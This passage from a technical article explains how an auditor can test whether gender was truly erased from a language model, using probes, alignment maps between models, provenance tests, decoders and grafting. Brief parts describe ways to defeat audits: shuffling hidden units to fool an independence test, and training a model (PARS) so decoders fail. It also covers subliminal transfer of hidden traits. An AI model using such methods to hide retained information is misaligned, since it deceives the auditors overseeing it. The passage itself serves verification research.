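Labels do not solve the problem if c is correlated with gender, as profession is. For example, in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) used adversarial training, which trains a model to defeat a probe, to remove information about negation words from a model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. The probe's accuracy fell only to a level above 50% that depended on how often the negation label matched the contradiction label. They point out that even perfect removal would leave the probe with this much accuracy, because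 the model still has to represent contradiction. The probe's accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether the removal worked.

They also prove that a probe can rely on other features when it has no need to. Their proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. For example, take four biographies with a gender coordinate and a profession coordinate:

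- women at (1, 1) and (3, −1)
- men at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1)

The gender coordinate separates the four biographies by gender perfectly, and profession is uncorrelated with gender. But a boundary based on gender alone comes within 1 of the nearest biographies, while one based on the sum of the two coordinates stays 1.41 away from all four. The max-margin classifier therefore gives profession as much weight as gender. If an eraser then sets the gender coordinate to zero, the probe's score depends only on profession.

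To get a cleaner probe, Kumar and colleagues train it on a subset in which the other label has only one value. In the gender audit, this would mean training the second model's probe only on nurses or only on surgeons. This method works only for features that the auditor has thought of and can label.

### Four candidates for the second model

For the second model, an auditor could use the original model, a copy trained from a different random start, a model from a different family, or a model that never learned the concept. The choice affects how the auditor should interpret a given result.

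| Second model | If the reading finds gender | If the reading finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | The eraser left part of the old encoding in place. | The old encoding is gone, but the audited model may hold gender in another form. |
| Same architecture and data, new random start | The audited model still matches an encoding that the eraser was not fitted to. Associations in the shared training data could also explain the match. | This is fairly good evidence of removal, because a map between such similar models should work well. |
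| Different model family | The finding does not depend on one developer's design, but common associations in web text could still explain it. | This is weak evidence unless the same procedure finds gender in the original model. |
| Never-learned model | If the reader produces facts that it never learned, they must have come from the audited model or the map. | The reader may lack the means to use the information, so the result is hard to interpret. |

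The original model is the easiest to align, since the audited model usually has the same coordinates, but it isn't independent. Its gender direction is the one the company set out to delete, so a clean result partly repeats the company's own test. The original is more useful for checking the test itself, because without it auditors can't tell a successful erasure from a prompt that never worked. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), an audit of image generators, counts a test case only if the original model draws the concept when asked and does not draw it otherwise. The original models drew their concepts on 92% of prompts on average. In 21% of all 15,600 cases, the original model met both conditions and the supposedly erased model still drew the concept.

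The best technical choice is probably the same model retrained from a new random initialization. Researchers have released such retrained versions of a few small open models, but for a large commercial model, only the company that built it could afford the training, so the company would again control the second model.

For an outside auditor, a second model from a different family is usually the realistic option. A low score is then ambiguous, because it could mean either that the erasure worked or that the map between the two models is poor. The auditor can tell which by running the original model, before erasure, through the same procedure.

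A model that never learned a concept can't supply a probe for it. It can act as a reader, as in a grafting experiment described later, where the model had never seen the facts in question, but it is mainly useful as a comparison. For gender, which has no natural forget set, such a model may not exist.

An outside auditor would do best to use a second model from a different family, along with the original model and, if one exists, a model that never learned gender. Running the test on the original model checks that it can find gender, and running it on the model that never learned gender shows what score to expect after a successful removal.

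### Testing whether two models share a starting point

If the second model is a fine-tuned version of the original, its gender direction will be close to the one the eraser deleted, and the audit could pass a model that an independent test would fail. Documentation can be wrong about whether models were trained independently. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a set of small public models released as having different random starting weights did not have them, so they had to train their own.

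Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a test that uses the weights. The hidden units in a layer have no natural order, so shuffling them consistently leaves the model's output unchanged. If two models started from separate random weights, the unit in one that best matches unit 17 in the other could be anywhere. If one is a fine-tune of the other, it will usually still be unit 17. The test works as follows:

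1. Match each unit in one model to a unit in the other, using the similarity of their weights or activations.
2. Calculate the rank correlation between the matched positions and the original positions.
3. Convert the correlation to a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if the models were independent.

The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the same architecture. Comparing outputs was much less reliable. CodeLlama, a fine-tune of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its output probabilities than some independently trained models did.

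A developer could defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. A second version therefore matches the units twice, once with each of two sets of weights that any such shuffle must rearrange in the same way, and checks whether the two matchings agree. This version also works across architectures, though its p-values no longer have a mathematical guarantee. On the 141 independent pairs, the p-values were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for independent models.

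An auditor who chooses a second model with a public training order can test whether the audited model derives from it, even if the audited model's weights are secret. The company only has to reveal the probabilities its model assigns to text. The test, from *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), relies on the fact that language models memorize recent training text better than older text. If a model assigns higher probability to texts that came later in another model's randomly shuffled training run, it probably derives from that model. The p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six of more than 40 fine-tunes of the open Pythia and OLMo models.

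### When one model learns from another's outputs

Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their random starting weights were independent, even if one was distilled from the other (trained to imitate its outputs). An audit needs a stricter standard, because a model distilled from the company's may inherit the way the company's model represents gender.

Subliminal learning shows how hard such inheritance can be to see. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered it, gave a teacher model a preference, such as a love of cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student then became more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

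The explanation depends on the student and teacher sharing starting weights. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has θ + Δ, where Δ is small. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this direction with Δ is |JΔ|², which is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any input tends to move the student towards the teacher's weights. With different starting weights, Δ is large and the approximation fails.

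This argument covers a single small training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines longer training in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The student imitated only outputs that stood for no digit, yet it still acquired a trait of the teacher. The gradient alignment stayed weakly positive throughout training and contributed to the effect.

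If shared starting weights were necessary, an auditor would only have to rule them out. The evidence is mixed:

- In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), number lists did not transfer preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. An OLMo student trained on a cat-loving Qwen's numbers answered "cat" 1.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% before.
- In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a million lists written by a cat-loving Qwen model led a Qwen student to answer "cat" 57% to 80% of the time. A Llama student did so in a few percent of answers, up from none in 1,000.
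- Tang and colleagues varied the starting weights, data order, training corpus, size and architecture of small models, and found some transfer in every condition. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students exceeded every control student, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those that did. When starting weights and data order both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

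Transfer between unrelated models therefore seems possible but usually weak when the student is trained only on numbers. It was more consistent when the student was trained on the teacher's full next-token probabilities. In that setting, a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is partly because those probabilities include the animal words themselves. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the training objective, transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one almost vanished.

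The effect can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that a student chose "wolf" 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with an empty one. They saw no effect when they trained all the weights instead of small add-on matrices, but Tang and colleagues did see one in Pythia. All this work shows that inspecting the training text is not enough to rule out inheritance, but it concerns simple preferences, mostly for animals, and does not establish that a student would inherit a teacher's encoding of gender.

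Tests for distillation are at an earlier stage. *Poster* (2026) describes a test that trains two groups of reference models, one distilled from the suspected teacher and one not, and measures which group the suspect model resembles. In its preliminary experiments, the two groups separated completely. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a method that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's. For now, an auditor may have to rely partly on the developer's account of where the training data came from.

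### Separately trained models still make the same mistakes

Two models can have different developers and starting weights and still learn the same associations from the same web pages. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate models in general. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

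Using more models helps less than one might hope. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. That measure probably overstates the problem, because it subtracts the same outcome from every forecast. Two forecasters who always say 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

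The closest evidence to an activation audit comes from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They trained linear probes on 15 models to judge whether statements were true, and measured how often two probes accepted the same false statement. If the probes wrongly accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of shared errors is

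p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Probes, which read activations, shared fewer errors than the models' own answers did (9.1% against 13.3%). This was almost entirely because the probes were more accurate, and their errors were no more independent.

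Improving a probe's accuracy can reduce shared errors more than lowering the correlation between the probes' errors. According to the formula, two probes with error rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.36 are both wrong on 4.2% of false statements. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, while halving one probe's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 2.9%. The exact figures will not carry over to detecting erased gender, which is a different task from judging statements. Still, an auditor choosing between two independently trained models should probably prefer the one in which the probe identifies gender more accurately, even if the other comes from a more distant family.

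## Fitting a map between the two models

After choosing a second model, the auditor fits the alignment map. The result depends heavily on the anchor data and on whether the auditor fits the map before or after the erasure.

### The procedure

The auditor fits the map in five steps:

1. Choose a layer in each model. In the audited model, this should be the edited layer or a later one. In the second model, it should be a layer where a probe reads gender well. The auditor should choose before seeing any gender results, because two models with 32 layers each offer 1,024 pairs of layers, and the best of 1,024 scores may look good by luck.
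2. Run the anchor data through both models and record the activations. Models split text into tokens differently, so the auditor needs a rule for pairing them. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, pair each token in one model with the token in the other that ends at the same character or, failing that, with the next one to end. Averaging over all the tokens in a biography is simpler.
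3. Subtract each model's average vector from its activations. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, found that the average accounted for roughly 30% to 70% of a vector's length in models that turn a whole text into one vector. Without this step, almost any two vectors look similar.
4. Fit the map on part of the anchor data.
5. Translate the remaining texts, then measure both the error and how well probes for unerased concepts work on the translations.

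### Rotations and affine maps

The most restricted map in common use is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Let the columns of X and Y be the centred vectors of the same N texts in the audited and the second model. If one model has fewer coordinates, the auditor can pad its vectors with zeros. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the matrix Q that minimises

‖QX − Y‖² subject to QᵀQ = I

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. Multiplying out gives

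‖QX − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QXYᵀ)

so the best Q is the one with the largest trace (sum of diagonal entries) in the last term. The singular value decomposition writes YXᵀ as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then equals tr(UᵀQV S). Since UᵀQV is itself orthogonal, none of its diagonal entries can exceed one, and the trace is largest when UᵀQV is the identity. The solution is therefore

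Q = UVᵀ

An affine map can also stretch, squash and combine directions. It minimises the average of ‖Ah_A + t − h_B‖², and the solution is

A = Cov(h_B, h_A) Σ_A⁻¹, t = μ_B − Aμ_A

where Σ_A is the covariance matrix of the audited model's representations and μ_A and μ_B are the two averages. In practice, people often add a small multiple of the identity to Σ_A, which keeps the weights from becoming very large.

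The affine map is more flexible but needs more data. Between two models with 4,096 coordinates each, the matrix A has about 16.8 million entries. With only 4,000 anchor texts, the map can usually reproduce every pair exactly, even if the texts have been shuffled so that the pairs are meaningless. A rotation can't do this, because it preserves the distances between texts, and after shuffling, those distances don't match across the two models.

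A rotation works well if mostly the same pairs of texts are similar in both models. *When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the dot products between pairs of texts differ between the two models by δ (as a root mean square), the best rotation leaves an average squared distance of at most √(2D) δ between matching vectors, where D is the number of coordinates. For vectors of length one with 768 coordinates, a δ of 0.01 guarantees an average cosine similarity of at least 0.80. A δ of 0.05 guarantees only about 0.02, although the actual alignment may be much better than the bound. In the paper's experiment with a film recommender retrained on successive months of data, a rotation worked better than a least-squares map both for finding similar films and for applying old genre classifiers to new vectors.

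Rotations suit two training runs of the same architecture, or an audit with few anchor texts. For models from different families, an affine map is probably better if the auditor has several times as many anchor texts as coordinates. Both kinds of map can change the scale of the gender score, so a cut-off chosen in the second model may no longer be in the right place. The auditor should therefore check how well the translated score ranks women above men, rather than rely on that cut-off.

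### Translation without paired texts

A company might hand over activations but withhold the texts behind them, for example because they contain customer data. The auditor then has no pairs to fit a map on. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, present a method for this situation called vec2vec. It trains small networks that convert each model's vectors into a shared space and back out into either model's space. Training pursues several aims at once:

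- A second set of networks, the discriminators, should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones.
- A vector converted into the shared space and back should return unchanged.
- A vector translated into the other model's space and back should also return unchanged.
- Texts that are similar before translation should be similar afterwards.

The map was trained on two sets of a million passages with no passage in common. Depending on the pair of models, 82% to 100% of translated vectors were closer to the correct text's vector than to any of about 8,000 others.

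They also tested whether a text's topic could be identified from its translated vector by finding the nearest topic label in the second model's space. On tweets with 19 possible topics, the nearest label was correct 24% to 38% of the time. Encoding the tweets and labels with a single model gave similar accuracy, 24% to 34%. The translations worked much less well on medical records. When the two models were built on different base networks, the ten nearest disease descriptions included a correct one for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 76% to 100% when a single model encoded both records and descriptions.

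Dar's mini-vec2vec replaces the networks with a linear map. It groups each model's vectors into 20 clusters and pairs the clusters by comparing their similarities to one another. After 30 rounds of this, it uses the paired clusters as reference points to match individual texts approximately. It then fits a rotation and refines it repeatedly. The correct text ranked first 96% to 100% of the time, and a run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor. Dar measured only how often texts matched, so it is unclear whether the linear version would do better on the medical records.

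Both methods work on the single vector that an embedding model produces for a text, and neither paper tests hidden layers of a language model. Auditing also adds a risk, because the discriminators reward translations that, as a group, look like the second model's vectors. If those vectors form a cluster of men and a cluster of women, training may push the map to produce two clusters even when gender has been erased from the first model, perhaps by splitting the texts by profession. An auditor who can obtain paired texts should therefore use them.

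### Freezing the map or refitting it

If the company provides the original model, the auditor can fit the map on that model's activations and then apply it unchanged to the audited model. This tests whether the old encoding of gender survives. The auditor can also refit the map on the audited model's activations, which may reveal gender information in parts of the activations that the first map doesn't use.

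Suppose the original model has two coordinates that carry gender:

x1 = z
x2 = z + noise

As before, z is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and the noise has variance one. A least-squares map into the second model's gender coordinate uses only x1, because x1 already predicts it perfectly. If the eraser deletes x1, the frozen map gives everyone a gender score of zero, so the auditor finds nothing. A refitted map uses the redundant copy in x2, which the frozen map missed, and the sign of its score is right about 84% of the time.

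The refitted map can also mislead. In the earlier example with nurses and surgeons, profession alone predicts gender with 80% accuracy. If the company deletes a gender coordinate and keeps a profession coordinate, the frozen map again returns zero, but the refitted map uses profession to predict gender with 80% accuracy.

The algebra explains why refitting is so sensitive to correlates. If w is the weight vector of the second model's gender probe, the refitted affine map turns it into

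Aᵀw = Σ_A⁻¹ Cov(h_A, w·h_B)

These are the weights of an ordinary least-squares regression that predicts the second model's gender score from the audited model's activations. Refitting an affine map is therefore equivalent to training a new linear probe on the audited model, with the second model's gender scores as labels. The probe will use anything in the activations that helps predict those scores. A refitted rotation is less able to do this because it has to fit all the other directions at the same time.

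A frozen map has a different weakness if the company changed the model's weights. Further training can move every concept to new coordinates, and the frozen map then fails whether or not gender survives. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports an example from a single training run of Pythia-70m. A tool for reconstructing activations, trained on one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), explained about 91% of the variance at that checkpoint. At another checkpoint 140,000 steps away, it did worse than guessing the average vector, but after a rotation it explained 73%. Unlearning usually involves far less training, so the drift should be smaller, but the auditor can't assume it is negligible.

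It is best to fit both maps and compare them:

| Frozen map | Refitted map | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds gender | Finds gender | At least part of the old encoding survives. |
| Finds nothing | Finds gender | A redundant copy or a new encoding exists, the coordinates have drifted, or the refitted map relies on a correlate. |
| Finds gender | Finds nothing | The refitted map had too few anchor texts, or unsuitable ones. |
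| Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Gender is gone, or neither map is good enough to carry it. |

No affine map can undo linear guardedness, so the choice between the two matters mainly when the erasure is imperfect, the company tested only one kind of text, or the reader is nonlinear.

### What the anchor data should contain

In the example with nurses and surgeons, the auditor can prevent the false alarm by choosing anchor biographies in which half of the nurses and half of the surgeons are women. Profession then no longer predicts the second model's gender coordinate, so the refitted map gives profession no weight. Balancing works only for correlates that the auditor can label, so unlabeled ones such as hobbies or writing style may still cause false alarms.

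Removing gender from the anchor data creates the opposite problem. If every anchor biography describes a woman, the data do not show how either model represents the difference between women and men. A least-squares map may then lose gender even in the original model. A rotation does a little better in principle, because once it has matched every other direction, only one line is left for gender, but this is a weak guarantee when activations are noisy and have thousands of coordinates.

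In two experiments, classifier accuracy after translation depended heavily on the anchor data. Gorbett and Jana trained classifiers on one embedding model's vectors and applied them to translated vectors from another. On a task that sorts encyclopedia entries by subject, accuracy was about 99% without translation and at least 98.6% with an affine map fitted on entries from the same dataset. When they fitted the map on unrelated text, accuracy fell to between 54% and 80%. Adding 128 relevant entries raised it to between 94% and 97%. They conclude that the relationship between two models is largely independent of the task, but the drop to 54% suggests that an auditor shouldn't rely on this.

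The second experiment concerns concept vectors. The average difference between a model's representations of happy and sad texts gives a happiness vector, and adding this vector to the model's activations makes its answers more cheerful. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, translated such vectors between three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a least-squares map. Another language model rated the answers for happiness from 0 to 10:

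| Condition | Happiness rating | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| No added vector | 3.8–5.6 | 0–4% |
| Map fitted on texts about the same concept | 7.3–9.3 | 88–98% |
| Map fitted on texts about another concept | 3.9–7.7 | 32–94% |

The good results with same-concept texts are partly guaranteed, because a linear map that translates every happy and sad text correctly must also translate the average difference between them correctly. The results with other concepts are better evidence of shared structure, and they vary a lot between pairs of models.

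How closely two models align also depends on the type of text. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models agreed most on natural sentences. Their alignment score was 0.38 on lists of real words, 0.34 on grammatical sentences made of invented words, and 0.31 on lists of invented words.

A reasonable anchor set for the gender audit would therefore be mostly natural biographies like those the company's claim covers, with equal numbers of women and men in each profession. The auditor might also fit a second map on general text that contains few biographies. This map will probably be less sensitive, but if it still reveals gender, the finding is harder to attribute to the choice of biographies.

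### How well separately trained models align

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neural networks trained on different data, and even on different media such as text and images, are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If they are right, good maps should exist between most pairs of capable models.

There is considerable evidence that language models are similar overall. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared five separately developed models with about a billion parameters, each for a different language. It used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that is high when texts similar in one model are also similar in the other. On matched texts, the models' last layers scored between 0.61 and 0.84, against a baseline of about 0.18.

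McCann tested whether a rotation can map activations between nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random starts. The test used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Without a rotation, an autoencoder trained on one copy explained between −211% and 75% of the variance in another copy's activations, where a negative figure is worse than guessing the average. After a single rotation, it explained 85% to 99%. These copies share an architecture, so they are an easier case than two models from different companies.

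Gorbett and Jana connected models from different families. They translated the final activations of Qwen2.5-7B into those of Llama-3-8B and used Llama's output layer to choose the words. The combination answered 70% of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, the same as Qwen alone. The reverse direction scored 58%, the same as Llama alone.

Accuracy was zero when they took activations from a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the models, and they conclude that models are compatible only in the last one or two layers. The test would probably have failed even with a perfect translation, because they fed the translated middle-layer activations straight into an output layer that normally receives final-layer activations. In McCann's experiment, rotations worked best in the middle of the network.

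In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) mapped several models onto a labelled dictionary of about 16,000 features from Google's Gemma 2 2B, using 500,000 passages as anchor data. In one test, they described a concept using the dictionary and looked for the matching feature in a Llama model. A rotation scored 0.97, where 1 means the right feature always came first, and a least-squares map scored 0.03, close to chance. The dictionary is very wide, though, and most of its features are inactive on any given text. Least-squares maps work well between ordinary layers, as the results from Huang and colleagues and from Gorbett and Jana show, so an auditor should try both methods.

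### Shared neighbours and different distances

Some of the evidence for convergence comes from flawed measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that common similarity scores rise with the number of coordinates even when two models have nothing in common. For vectors of random noise, CKA is roughly d/(n + d), where d is the number of coordinates and n is the number of texts. With 4,096 coordinates and 1,024 texts, two unrelated models would score about 0.8. Searching many pairs of layers for the highest score inflates it further.

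Their correction is to shuffle the pairing between the two models' inputs many times and record the score each time. If τ is the level that only 5% of the scores exceed, an observed score s becomes

s_cal = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

for measures with a maximum of one. If τ is 0.8, an impressive score of 0.85 becomes 0.25. If the auditor searches over layers, each shuffle has to repeat the whole search.

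Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a language model and an image model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it, and the corrected scores did not increase systematically with model size. A measure of whether two models agree on each item's ten nearest neighbours still had a correlation of about 0.85 after correction. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

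This weakens the general argument for expecting a good map but doesn't rule one out. The experiments compare text with images or video, and two language models have much more in common. They also test whether similarity increases with model size, and similarity can be high without increasing. An affine map also doesn't need distances between activations to match across the models. If one model's activations were a copy of the other's with some directions stretched tenfold, most distances would differ, but an affine map could still translate them perfectly.

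However, shared neighbours alone don't guarantee that a linear map will fit. When a sheet of paper is rolled into a tube, its points keep nearly all their neighbours, but no affine map can unroll it. The trend in SVCCA, a similarity measure that is much less sensitive to stretching, also disappeared after the correction. The auditor therefore has to show that a map works for the two models being compared.

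### Good translation can still lose a concept

A map with a small average error may still fail on the concept that matters. If gender accounts for 1% of the variance in the second model's activations, a map could lose gender completely and still explain 99% of the variance.

The medical records in Jha and colleagues' vec2vec experiments come close to this. For one pair of models, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 with the correct ones. But the ten nearest disease descriptions included a correct one for only 19% of records, compared with 20% without translation.

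McCann's results are similar. After the rotation, the autoencoder reconstructed activations well, but individual features did not respond to the same texts in both copies of the model. The correlation between a feature's activity in one copy and another averaged only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer. In a much smaller model from the same study, the autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise that had the same averages and covariances as real activations. Good reconstruction may therefore show little more than that the rotation matched the overall shape of the two sets of activations.

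A single measure can also overstate how well a concept transfers. In Atlas-Alignment, the AUROC for individual features was between 0.81 and 0.86, but average precision, which rewards a ranking for putting true examples near the top, was only 0.36 to 0.49. Chance level for average precision was 0.046, so the map did carry information about these features, but many of the top-ranked texts were wrong.

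### Validating the map on concepts that nobody erased

The auditor therefore needs to test the map on individual concepts, preferably ones that the company did not erase, such as nationality, age or the tone of a biography. A probe trained directly on the audited model can confirm that the model still contains these concepts. If the second model's probe can't detect them in the translated activations, the map is at fault.

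For each control concept, the auditor can calculate how much of the second model's ability to read it survives translation:

retention = (AUROC after translation − 0.5) / (AUROC in the second model − 0.5)

If a probe for tone has an AUROC of 0.95 on the second model's own activations and 0.80 on translated ones, retention is 0.30/0.45, or about 67%. Shuffling the anchor pairs and refitting the map should reduce retention to around zero.

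The control concepts should be about as hard for the map to preserve as gender. Preserving the difference between English and French is an easy test, because language accounts for a large share of the variance. Suitable controls account for about as much variance as gender and appear about as often in the texts. The anchor data should also treat the controls and gender alike. If the auditor balances gender within each profession, the controls need the same balancing, because a map fitted on texts that vary strongly in tone, for example, will preserve tone unusually well.

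The auditor should run these tests on the frozen and refitted maps separately. If the frozen map works for the controls in the original model but not in the audited one, the coordinates have drifted, and the map's failure to find gender is uninformative. If it works equally well for the controls in both models, drift is a less likely explanation for that failure.

Finding gender in the original model is a more direct test than any control concept. If the company withholds that model, the controls are the main evidence that the map could have carried gender. The auditor should then report the lowest retention among the controls as well as the average, since gender may be one of the concepts the map carries badly.

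## Reading the audited model's activations with the second model

Once the map works on the control concepts, the auditor can apply the second model's gender probe to the translated activations or feed them into the second model's later layers. A simpler method is to train a new probe on the audited model's own activations, which requires no second model.

Most of the relevant experiments concern unlearned facts, such as an author's name, rather than attributes like gender. Facts are a cleaner test because a question about an author can leave out the name, whereas most biographies contain "he" or "she".

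### The baseline a second model has to beat

A language model's last step is its output layer, a matrix that turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave each layer of an unlearned model its own copy of this matrix, called a decoder. They trained each decoder on 80% of the forget set to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's activations, then tested it on the other 20%.

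On a benchmark of news articles, the decoders recovered substantial parts of the memorised text from several layers of the unlearned models. The models' own score for continuing an article word for word had fallen from 56.3 before unlearning to between 0.0 and 0.3 after the three most effective existing methods. Scores for short factual answers fell less, from 63.7 to between 38.7 and 53.4 with existing methods, and decoders at the last few layers did better than the models' own outputs.

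For example, Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish in 2005. When asked for the year after unlearning with a method called NPO, the model output 2004, but a decoder applied three layers before the end output 2005. After unlearning with two other methods, the model output 2001 and 2000, while the decoder again output 2005.

Which unlearning method looked most effective also depended on the type of test. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, a model unlearned with RMU answered only 31.2% correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing and below the 41.6% and 42.5% for models unlearned with two other methods. An earlier test with linear probes had also favoured RMU. But when the decoders wrote out full answers, they recovered more from the RMU model than from the other two.

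An activation can contain information that does not show in the model's output. The softmax function turns the output layer's scores into probabilities, and it depends only on the differences between scores. If moving the activation along a direction v raises every token's score by 2, the probabilities stay the same, so nothing encoded along v affects the output.

Reisizadeh and colleagues prove a more general version. Let S be the answer, h the activation and μ_S the average position along v when the answer is S. Let τ² be the variance of the noise along v, and let ε be the largest change in any token's score per unit of movement, ignoring any change common to all tokens. Then, given the prompt, the information about S in the output is at most

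ε² Var(μ_S)

while the information in the activation is at least

I(S; h) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

Here N is the entropy power, which equals the variance if μ_S is normally distributed. With a variance of 4, τ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, the activation holds at least 1.16 bits about the answer and the output holds at most 0.0006 bits. The proof assumes normally distributed noise that is independent of the prompt and the answer, but the basic point holds without that assumption. A decoder with different weights can be sensitive to v, and so can the second model's output layer, as long as the map carries v across.

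The decoder results have some weaknesses as evidence of retained knowledge:

- The decoders are large. For the model with a billion parameters, each has about 263 million weights, and the researchers trained it on 320 questions and answers about invented authors.
- The 400 questions in that set concern only 20 authors, and the paper describes a split between questions, not between authors. A decoder could therefore learn something about an author from the training questions and use it on the test questions.
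- The paper reports no decoders trained on a never-learned model, so we don't know how many of the answers a decoder could have produced without any retained knowledge.

Even so, a second model has to improve on this method, which takes little compute and requires no map. A second model might do better when the auditor has few examples of the forgotten material, or when the company has trained its model to defeat decoders. Reisizadeh and colleagues developed a method for such training, called PARS. In the stag party example, the decoder failed on the PARS model, producing "2 Silicon Valley techies". This failure is weak evidence that the material was removed, because PARS had trained the model to defeat decoders at that layer.

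### Grafting an activation into a model that never learned the facts

In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) came closer to reading one model with another. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. The first copy trained on all the authors and the second on all but ten, so the second copy never learned about those ten.

For each token of each answer about the ten authors, the experiment went as follows:

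1. Give both models the question and the correct answer up to that token.
2. At a chosen layer, replace the never-learned model's activation at the last position with the other model's activation at the same layer and position.
3. Let the never-learned model's remaining layers finish the computation.
4. Check whether the most probable next token is the correct one.

Without the graft, the never-learned model predicted 61% of the tokens correctly. With it, the figure was 100%.

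The never-learned model predicted 61% of the tokens correctly without having encountered these authors, because most of an answer is ordinary English and the model received the correct earlier tokens at every step. For example, one question asks for the full name of a geology author born in Karachi on a given date. A model can predict "The author's full name is" without having learned that the name is Hina Ameen. When the never-learned model had to write the whole answer itself, it gave the name as Anaya Jehangir. The remaining 39% of tokens are therefore the interesting ones, and the graft corrected all of them.

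An auditor could use the same scale for an unlearned model:

share recovered = (accuracy with graft − accuracy alone) / (accuracy with original model's graft − accuracy alone)

If a graft from the unlearned model raised accuracy from 61% to 70%, the share recovered would be 0.09/0.39, or about 23%.

The choice of layer also matters. A graft at the last layer is almost guaranteed to succeed, because only a normalisation step and the output layer follow it, and these are probably almost the same in two fine-tuned copies of one model. How early a graft can succeed is more informative. For each token, Kim and colleagues found the earliest layer at which grafting succeeded and kept succeeding at every later layer. This layer varied widely between tokens, so an auditor who reads only one layer may find some facts and miss others.

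Kim and colleagues also compared three lenses, which turn an activation at any layer into a prediction of the next token. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's own output layer, while the other two require extra training. The logit lens identified this layer most accurately. They suspect that the trained lenses can predict the token before the model's own prediction has settled. That may help an audit, which aims to find any usable trace, but it also means that a trained reader's success doesn't show that the model would use the information.

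### Why the reader should not have learned the facts

Many experiments that move activations between models use a reader model whose weights already store the fact being looked for. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model completing "The Space Needle is located in". If researchers corrupt its activations, restore some of them and get "Seattle", the restored activations may contain the answer, or they may contain only the subject, with the later layers supplying "Seattle" from their weights.

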